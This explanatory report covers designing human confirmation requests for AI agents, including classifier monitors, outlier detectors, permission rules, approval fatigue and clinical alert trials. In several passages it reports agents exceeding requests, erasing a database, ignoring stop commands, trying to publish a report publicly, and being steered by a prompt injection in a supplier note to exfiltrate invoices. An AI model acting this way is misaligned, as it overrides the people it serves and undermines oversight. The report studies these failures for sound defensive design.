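The simplest method is to look up each action in a list that shows whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. The lookup uses the action's name, sometimes with a detail such as the amount or the recipient. The system should ask a person about any action that isn't on the list.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that policy should determine which actions are high-impact and tie them to specific tools, so that the model does not have to infer this from the wording of a request. A fixed list of actions that always require confirmation therefore suits high-impact actions. If a clinic puts "send prescription" on that list, the system will ask the doctor to confirm an order for lisinopril, however routine it looks.

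An action's name reveals little about its consequences, which limits the usefulness of a list of actions that require confirmation. The same delete command can remove a spare thumbnail or the only copy of a deed. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should ask, demonstrated the problem with a deliberately crude rule that looked for certain words and phrases. The rule matched the majority view of three human annotators in 69.1 percent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models tested. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. Anyone buying or building such a list should test it on similar pairs, because a high overall score can hide this failure.

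Users also loosen lists to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written their own rules allowing certain commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which can delete files as easily as a delete command can.

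In medicine, lists of triggers have grown into large sets of rules that raise many alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug interactions with a model trained on pharmacists' past interventions. At three Korean hospitals, the system flagged 19 to 32 percent of prescriptions for drugs that prevent blood clots. During pilot testing, some alerts were wrong because the software had retrieved outdated laboratory results. According to research cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

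### Statistical comparison with past behaviour

A statistical detector uses past records to estimate what is normal. Its designer chooses the features to compare, such as drug, dose, age and diagnosis, and the software scores each proposed action by how uncommon its combination of features is among earlier cases. The system requests confirmation for any action that scores above a cut-off. If nearly every adult on a drug has taken between 5 and 40 milligrams, an order for 400 will score very high, even if no one has written a rule about that drug.

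Researchers have tested this idea on prescriptions for more than a decade. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2012) applied it to the care of patients after heart surgery. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya, 2017) searched existing outpatient records. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (Segal and colleagues, 2019) used a commercial system, MedAware, in live practice, and *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes another study of MedAware at two academic medical centres in Boston. A newer trial, *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), followed 44 doctors at a Taiwanese hospital for a year. Its software flagged drugs that did not fit any diagnosis in the patient's chart.

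| Study | Alerts | Share judged valid or acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery patients | 222 alerts rated by experts | 25 to 66 percent, highest for the strongest outliers |
| Schiff and colleagues | 15,693 among 747,985 outpatients | About 75 percent of 300 reviewed alerts pointed to a possible error |
| Segal and colleagues | 282 from 78,017 prescriptions (0.4 percent) | 135 prescriptions changed or stopped (48 percent) |
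| Boston centres | 10,668 | 79.7 percent of a random sample were clinically valid |
| Liu and colleagues | 10,006 from 438,558 prescriptions (2.3 percent) | Doctors accepted 57 percent |

These results are much better than those of most rule-based alerts, but the last column measures different things in different rows. A "possible error" in a chart may turn out to be a sensible exception. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis, which improves the record but doesn't prevent a wrong prescription. Earlier work with the software had found that most of the drugs it flagged were appropriate but lacked a recorded diagnosis. Acceptance also fell from 72 to 51 percent during the year.

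None of these figures measures the share of all errors caught. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that in those using outlier methods, often more than 75 percent of alerts were correct. The studies did not systematically measure the share of errors caught. To measure it, someone would have to read a sample of the prescriptions that raised no alert, much as lawyers sample the documents a search has discarded.

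A system that raises fewer and better alerts can still miss more errors. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and its alerts led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If the second figure is per alert, as seems likely, the older system still prompted about twelve times as many changes in total. Some of those changes may have corrected errors that MedAware did not flag.

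A statistical detector also treats a common mistake as normal. This is especially dangerous with agents because an agent can produce enough records to change what counts as normal. If an agent orders the wrong dose for a month and the detector adds those orders to its history, the wrong dose stops looking unusual. The history should contain only actions taken by people or confirmed by a reviewer. New patients are also a problem because they have no history of their own, so the detector has to compare them with other patients.

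### A second model that judges each action

Another AI model can compare what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. Claude Code's *auto mode* is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles each action:

1. The system lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the user's project, without further checks.
2. It sends most other actions to a *classifier*, a separate model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system removes the agent's own explanations and the contents of any files or web pages the agent has read.
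3. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same input. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it.
5. If the second stage also objects, the system blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user.

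If the system blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, it returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the process instead.

Since 2026, auto mode has also had *hard denies*, actions the classifier is never supposed to approve, even if the user asks for them. The main one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also add their own hard denies.

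Removing the agent's explanations keeps claims such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" from influencing the classifier. Removing the contents of files and web pages keeps out instructions that an attacker may have planted there. When Anthropic included both, the classifier was worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request.

The full system blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude went too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) did not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history.

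Apollo Research, a safety company, later attacked the classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, including whether a destination was public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, though Anthropic warns that this is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

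A clinic would have to adapt this design. A classifier that receives only "renew her usual medicines" and the resulting order can detect an extra drug that nobody requested, but not that the patient is pregnant or that her kidneys are failing. Those facts are in the chart, which the agent has read but the classifier has not. The clinic's system would have to fetch the relevant results directly from the laboratory and give them to the classifier, just as Claude Code now supplies the state of the user's files before a destructive command.

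Models with suitable information can be good at choosing which actions to flag. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists working alone missed 45 percent of inappropriate prescriptions, while those who had a language model's warnings missed 2 percent. The model helped most with questions that drug references can answer, such as whether a dose suits the condition, and less with judgements about an individual patient. It also raised 15 false alarms, and the pharmacists accepted five of them.

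### Rules written by the user

Users can also set the policy themselves. The software assigns each action to a category, and the user's rule for that category determines whether the system allows the action, asks for confirmation or refuses. Yan (2026) tested this approach in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study for which Yan published the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

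The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks participants had assigned. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

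The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent in the group that had to approve every action and 54 percent in the group with the model. The adjusted difference from the first group was 20.1 percentage points (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the second was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

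Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action involving private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything participants had requested, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the careful choice.

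The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. They did not reliably save time after accounting for the time spent writing them, though they might over a longer period of use.

The experiment compared whole designs, so it cannot show why people in the third group approved more. Participants also risked no real money or data. Those who joined late all went into the rule-writing group, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the participants Yan had assigned at random.

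Real systems can also miscategorise tools, a problem the experiment avoided by fixing the categories in advance. In a separate test, Yan had a language model categorise tools from their names and descriptions. A "never" rule based on its labels failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others.

The four categories may have been too broad for anyone to give a firm answer. A clinic can write narrower rules, such as allowing appointment reminders to a patient's registered number and never sending a chart to an address outside the organisation. Before the rules take effect, the clinic should apply them to last month's actions and count how many would have triggered a request for confirmation.

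### Why most requests may be false alarms

A detector can seem accurate and still produce mostly needless requests, because nearly all of an agent's actions are right. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are wrong, and that a detector catches 90 percent of wrong actions but also flags 5 percent of correct ones. It will flag nine wrong actions and about 500 correct ones, so only about 1.8 percent of its requests for confirmation will be justified.

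If *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *s* the detector's catch rate and *a* its false alarm rate, the share of requests that are justified is:

*s* × *p* / [*s* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)]

| Detector | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Requests per 10,000 actions | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 percent | 5 percent | 509 | 1.8 percent |
| Perfect catch rate | 100 percent | 5 percent | 510 | 2.0 percent |
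| Fewer false alarms | 90 percent | 0.5 percent | 59 | 15 percent |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93.4 percent | 8.5 percent | 858 | 1.1 percent |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83 percent | 0.4 percent | 48 | 17 percent |

The proportion of requests that flag a wrong action barely changes if the system catches every error, but it rises more than eightfold if the false alarm rate falls to a tenth of its original level. The last two rows apply Anthropic's measured rates to the same invented 10,000 actions and count each block as a request. The second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets through roughly one more wrong action.

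This problem gets worse as agents improve. If only 5 actions in 10,000 are wrong, the original detector still sends about 504 requests, but fewer than 1 percent of them are justified. A designer who tuned the detector for one agent may have to retune it for a more reliable one.

The Korean prescribing study shows the same effect. At the hospital where Jeong and colleagues developed their system, 2.6 percent of prescriptions were wrong and 13.6 percent of alerts required a pharmacist to intervene. In the first test at another hospital, 5.3 percent were wrong and 18.8 percent of alerts required intervention, even though the system flagged a larger share of the correct prescriptions there. A supplier's figure for the share of valid alerts may therefore not hold at a hospital with a different error rate.

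### Where to set the threshold

It is acceptable for few confirmation requests to be justified if interruptions cause little disruption and errors do serious harm. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to weigh the two. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

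Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, weighted the values by their probability, and chose the option with the highest expected value. If the program can only act or do nothing, it should act when the chance that the user wants the action exceeds:

*p*\* = *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

Here *L*₁ is the loss from taking an action the user does not want, and *L*₂ is the loss from not taking one the user does want. If an unwanted action costs $200 and failing to take a wanted one costs $10, the program should act only when it is more than about 95 percent sure that the user wants the action.

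The option of asking creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and the other between asking and acting. For an agent that has already proposed an action, the same reasoning gives three expected costs. Let *p* now be the chance that this particular action is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, *B* the cost of blocking a correct action, *c* the cost of an interruption, and *s* the share of wrong actions that the person refuses when asked:

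- **Allow:** *p* × *H*
- **Ask:** *c* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *H*
- **Block:** (1 − *p*) × *B*

Asking has a lower expected loss than allowing when *p* is greater than *c* / (*s* × *H*). It has a lower expected loss than blocking when *p* is less than (*B* − *c*) / [*B* + (1 − *s*) × *H*].

Suppose an interruption costs $1, a wrong action does $200 of harm, and blocking a correct action costs $10 because the user has to do the job by hand. If the user catches every error, the system should ask whenever the chance of error is between 0.5 and 90 percent. If the user catches only 60 percent of errors, the range shrinks to between about 0.8 and 10 percent, and the system should block anything riskier. If the user catches less than about 10 percent, asking is never the best option at these costs. The human testers in one of Anthropic's experiments had a catch rate only slightly above that.

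The more false alarms a detector raises, the more attentive people must be for its requests to be worth sending. At the same costs, the 509 requests are worth sending only if the person refuses at least 28 percent of the nine wrong actions. For the 59 requests from the detector with fewer false alarms, the threshold is about 3 percent.

Horvitz also noted that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. LookOut learned how long people usually spent reading a message and delayed its offer accordingly. It also let users set the two thresholds themselves, which may be more practical for an office that cannot assign a value to every outcome.

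The calculation needs a probability, but many detectors produce only a score. To convert scores into probabilities, the office can group past requests by score and work out what share of each group was justified. It should also check some actions that scored too low to trigger a request, because otherwise it won't know how many errors fall below the threshold. The result of the calculation cannot override a legal duty to obtain approval.

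### Whether the agent can decide when to ask

The agent is in some ways best placed to decide when to ask for confirmation, because it has the request, the files and the result of every step so far. *DelegationBench* tested how well ten models decide this. In each of 156 short scenarios, a model read an instruction and a proposed action, then chose to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse.

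Every model chose to act less often, by 78 to 100 percentage points, when the instruction no longer asked for the proposed action. Making the action irreversible had a smaller effect, a drop of 17 to 63 points depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is a concern for agents that send email.

A model's answers were also a poor guide to its behaviour. When Pochampally gave the models tools and had them carry out some of the same tasks, every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. Asking the same question in different ways also changed how often a single model chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points. To find out whether an agent will ask before deleting a file, an office therefore has to run it on a copy of the files and watch what it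 does, rather than rely on what it says it would do.

The annotators, three computer science students, often disagreed, so the scenarios do not always have one right answer. Three of the models took a further test with written rules that determined the correct decision, and they did far better, following the rules with 97 to 100 percent accuracy. "Ask before permanently deleting anything" is therefore a much better instruction than "ask when appropriate".

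Even a clear instruction does not guarantee that an agent will comply, as Lemkin found when Replit's agent erased his database. Yan describes a similar case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Agents can still raise doubts that no outside detector could. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes problems that an agent can recognise before it starts from those that appear only once it is working. For example, an agent asked to update Maria Santos's address may discover halfway through that the clinic has two patients with that name. Neither a list of risky actions nor a classifier that cannot read the patient database would reveal this.

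An agent can also resolve some of its doubts without asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one busy person and can search existing records for a missing fact. When an agent has no other work, the best policy depends on how many searches have already failed. An agent with other work should often ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Searching can help with missing facts, but it can't supply permission that nobody has given.

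The safest system passes the agent's questions to a person. If the agent doesn't ask, the system still checks the action against the fixed list and any other detector before letting it run.

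## Designing a confirmation request that people read

When a system stops an agent to ask for permission, people usually give it. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often they do so when the action is dangerous. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

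Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused a dangerous command, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have helped little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6 percent.

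The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and they were judging commands, not prescriptions. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. It did not report whether it placed the dangerous request at random, so testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the next day that he believed automatic review was better than constant approvals. He added that it still missed 11 percent, and said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

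Data from ordinary use fit the experiment. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions, but most of those actions are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude submits for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users see it before the agent has done any work that a refusal would waste. Users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach, not because they have found a danger. Nobody planted errors in the plans, so the data cannot show that people catch more errors in plans than in requests for single actions.

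### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue has two causes. Repetition dulls attention, so a person may look at a request without taking it in. People also learn that reading requests rarely turns up a problem. If one request in 500 is wrong and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, someone has to read for more than four hours to find one wrong action, while clicking "allow" takes a second. Training and reminders might help with wandering attention, but only fewer or better requests make reading worth the time.

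Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants corrected the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

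In 65 of the 71 tasks, these participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in 23 tasks it was too general to help. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have. The participants were judging finished code, not answering permission requests, but people answering requests can also check the wrong thing, as when a doctor opens a chart and looks at the wrong page. A request should therefore name the check that would expose the suspected error.

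Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly gone wrong, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

Badly written requests make the fatigue worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever setup.py contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security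 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products consist of a one-line raw command.

### What hospitals learned about clicking, typing and waiting

Hospitals were testing confirmation requests long before professionals used autonomous software agents. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. When clinicians in one group opened the order screen, they saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the screen would open. A control group did neither.

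To find mistakes, the researchers counted orders that a clinician withdrew within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient. Interviews confirmed that about 76 percent of these had been for the wrong patient. Clicking reduced the odds of an order being withdrawn and re-placed in this way by 16 percent (95% CI 2 to 28), and typing reduced them by 40 percent (95% CI 29 to 50). Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the reduction from typing as 41 percent. The measure leaves out wrong orders that nobody noticed, so the effect on those is unknown.

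Typing a patient's initials requires the clinician to have a particular patient in mind, which clicking a button does not. Typing them should also help when an agent has opened the wrong chart, an error that links to sources cannot reveal. The method works only if the clinician types the initials from memory or from the patient's wristband. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar system in which the request covered about three quarters of the screen. The patient's details remained visible behind it, so clinicians could copy them without checking who the patient was.

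Typing also adds time to each ordering session. The same project measured about 6 seconds at first and 4 seconds for people used to the system, and it cites 6.6 seconds for Adelman's version. Columbia University reports 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 in the year before the trial. If typing takes 6.6 seconds, prevents 40 percent of those errors, and each order has its own session, clinicians spend about eight hours typing for each wrong order prevented. They spend less time when a session contains several orders.

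A later project at five emergency departments in New York made clinicians wait at least 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and that each error avoided took 1.5 hours of physicians' time. The Hospitalist reports that the reduction was 30 percent at first and 25 percent two years later. The study compared the departments before and after the change, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

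Some safeguards don't require the user to respond. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* studied more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40 percent lower odds of these events at a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with a photograph may differ from those without one. But a photograph takes none of the clinician's time and cannot add to approval fatigue, so a clinic can reasonably try it before adding another confirmation request.

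### When a block works too well

The University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger intervention in 2006. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how researchers randomised 1,971 clinicians to either a near-absolute block on ordering the two drugs together or the usual practice, a warning call from a pharmacist. A clinician who met the block could phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular type of pneumonia.

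Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 percent of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5 percent of 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered the block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

Four patients in the blocked group did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin for one and three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had questioned at the outset whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the block.

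About one in 13 of the 52 patients affected by the blocks had treatment delayed or omitted. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so it is unclear whether it did more good than harm. Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative, such as when isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, is ordered for a pregnant woman.

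*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported that alerts improved prescribing. In one study, however, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment. Anyone who introduces a confirmation request should check what happens after people refuse an action as well as after they approve one.

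### What the request should contain

An action can look harmless to a reader who doesn't know what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

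They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instruction and a full log added | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 38.6 seconds |
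| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more). It made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, where each of the fuller screens led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

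The high share of unsafe requests probably kept these volunteers alert. Even with the plainest screen, they refused 45 percent of unsafe actions, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks also differed, so the share of unsafe requests may not explain the whole gap. Nobody has yet shown how much a better screen still helps when only one request in several hundred is wrong.

Refusals of harmless actions also matter more when errors are rare. If one in 1,000 requests were for a wrong action and the rates in the table held, replacing the plainest screen with the best would stop 0.3 more wrong actions and about 58 more correct ones. People who seldom see an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer correct ones than that, but the system should still make a mistaken refusal easy to reverse.

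The request should open with the exact action and its target, in terms the reader uses at work, such as the patient, drug and dose, or the folder and number of files. The system should take these details from its own record of the pending action, because an agent that writes the request may present its own misreading as fact. The user's original instruction should appear word for word beside the action, so that nobody has to remember what they asked for. If the action changes after approval, the system should ask again.

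A confirmation request must give a specific reason for the interruption. A doctor who reads "ten times the current dose" knows what to look at, but "high-risk action" could appear on every request. The wording should not recommend approval. Yan followed this rule in the experiment on permission rules.

The request should include or link directly to evidence from outside the agent, and note where evidence is missing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task in which every check of a connection to an outside service had passed. A monitoring tool found that the checks had reused an old stored response, and the agent then told the user that nobody had verified the live connection.

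Software is only moderately good at finding the right evidence. Sun and colleagues gave eight AI models the records of real coding sessions and asked them to identify a decision that the user later objected to. Even when a tool had organised the records, the best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61 percent of sessions. Without that tool, the average for three of the models fell from 67 percent in the shortest sessions to 42 percent in the longest. A request should therefore link to the whole chart or log as well as to the selected passages.

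Finally, the request should state which effects of the action can't be undone and when they become permanent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed, because people weigh its risk when they decide whether to permit it. For example, "You can restore these files until 4 January" is more useful than a general warning about deletion.

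### Refusing, and not answering

If approving takes one click and refusing opens a form, tired people will approve. The two buttons should be the same size, neither should be preselected, and any explanation for a refusal should be optional. Each button should also be labelled with its result. A button labelled "Keep 50 micrograms" is harder to click by mistake than one labelled "Cancel", which could mean cancelling the order or the change.

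Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to refuse either a single action or the whole approach behind it. If users can refuse only the action, the agent may look for another way to do what they objected to. In an incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. If the user had refused only that site, Claude might have asked to use a different public site. An instruction to keep the report inside the company would have ruled out all public sites.

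The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Silence should never count as approval of an action that needs it. For a deletion or a payment, the system should do nothing and ask again later. In a clinic, doing nothing can be dangerous, as the Pennsylvania trial showed, so an unanswered request to renew an epilepsy drug should go to a second clinician well before the patient's tablets run out. The request should show the deadline and what will happen then, because a doctor who knows that a colleague will see it at 5 pm can safely leave it for an hour.

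### Asking less often

Good requests take longer to read, so a system should make fewer of them. People spent 33 seconds on the best screen in the table. At that rate, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, and ten would take less than six. The person can approve routine steps once, as part of a plan. The system then interrupts only if the agent departs from the plan or reaches an action that needs its own approval. For example, a records manager might approve a plan to delete expired supplier contracts, then see a new request when the agent finds contracts without an expiry date.

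A long series of approvals is weak evidence that someone wants the system to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that the approvals may reflect fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code's users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. If a system offers to remember an answer, it should limit the permission to a narrow type of action and let it expire.

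An undo button can replace the confirmation request for actions that people can reverse. The agent acts, a short notice describes what it did, and the person has some time to reverse it. Unlike the delay in the New York emergency departments, which held up every order, an undo period takes up nobody's time when the action is right. A system can create this period for an email by holding it for a few minutes before sending.

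People's stated preferences support this division. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 objected to this, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to read it. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks.

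One of those other tasks had higher stakes. The agent had to identify the right version of an assignment, but it left the student to submit it. The students apparently cared less about the stakes than about whether the agent did something that another person would see and nobody could undo. The tasks differed in other ways, and everyone did them in the same order. The students gave their ratings after a single surprising email. After fifty emails, they might have wanted fewer requests or stopped reading them.

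Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file while planning their schedule. A notice would have been enough, since anyone can delete an unwanted file.

Designers should reserve typing, waiting and other effortful steps for rare actions that could do severe harm. If every renewal requires these steps, clinicians start doing them out of habit, and the time they take soon outweighs the benefit.

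### A request about a tenfold dose

Suppose an agent updates prescriptions from hospital letters. A letter about a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, gives the dose as "50.0 micrograms". The agent misses the decimal point and prepares an order for 500. A poor request might look like this:

> The agent wants to run update_order (id 48213, dose 500).
>
> Buttons: **Allow** (highlighted), Cancel

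A better one would be:

> **Alan Reed, born 4 May 1951: change levothyroxine from 50 to 500 micrograms a day?**
>
> We are asking because this is ten times the dose he has taken since March 2024.
>
> Source: hospital letter of 2 December. *The request shows an image of the line with the dose.*
>
> His last thyroid test, on 12 November, was normal.
>
> If you approve, the pharmacy receives the order at once. You cannot undo a dose he has taken.
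>
> *Buttons of equal size:* Keep 50 micrograms, Order 500 micrograms, Enter another dose
>
> If nobody answers by 5 pm, the dose stays at 50 and the request goes to Dr Osei. Mr Reed has tablets until 28 December.

The poor request omits the patient, drug, unit and previous dose. To find the mistake, the doctor would have to look up the order, the chart and the letter, and the highlighted button encourages them to skip this. The better version shows the two doses side by side, with an image of the hospital's own words. The image matters because the agent's transcription would repeat the error and appear to confirm the order. The normal thyroid test is another reason to doubt that anyone intended such an increase.

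A doctor who wants the higher dose can order it without phoning anyone, which avoids the delays in the Pennsylvania trial. The system should send this type of request only for extreme changes, because a doctor who sees it whenever a dose goes from 50 to 75 micrograms will soon stop reading it.

Because such a change is rare and could do serious harm, a clinic might add a step by asking the doctor to type the intended dose. The doctor would have to do this before seeing the agent's proposal, or they could copy "500" from the heading. Adelman and colleagues tested typing as a way to confirm identity, not doses, so a clinic should test this step with planted errors before relying on it.

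### A request about a bulk deletion

A records manager has told an agent to delete expired supplier contracts. The agent selects a whole folder, which also contains contracts without an expiry date. A poor request shows the command:

> Run "rm -rf /shared/contracts/2019"?
>
> Buttons: **Allow**, Always allow, Deny

A better request shows its effect:

Before deleting a large batch of files, an agent could show a confirmation request headed "Delete 1,204 files from Contracts 2019?" The request quotes the user's instruction of 1 December, "Delete expired supplier contracts," and explains that the agent is asking because 17 of the files have no expiry date and the job usually deletes 30 to 60 files a night. It suggests checking the 17 undated files first, and links to each of them and to the full list. It also states that the user can restore all the files until 4 January, after which no copy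 will remain. Three buttons of equal size give the options: "Delete nothing", "Delete only the 1,187 expired files" and "Delete all 1,204". The request ends by explaining that if nobody answers, the files will stay where they are and the system will ask again the next day at 9 am.

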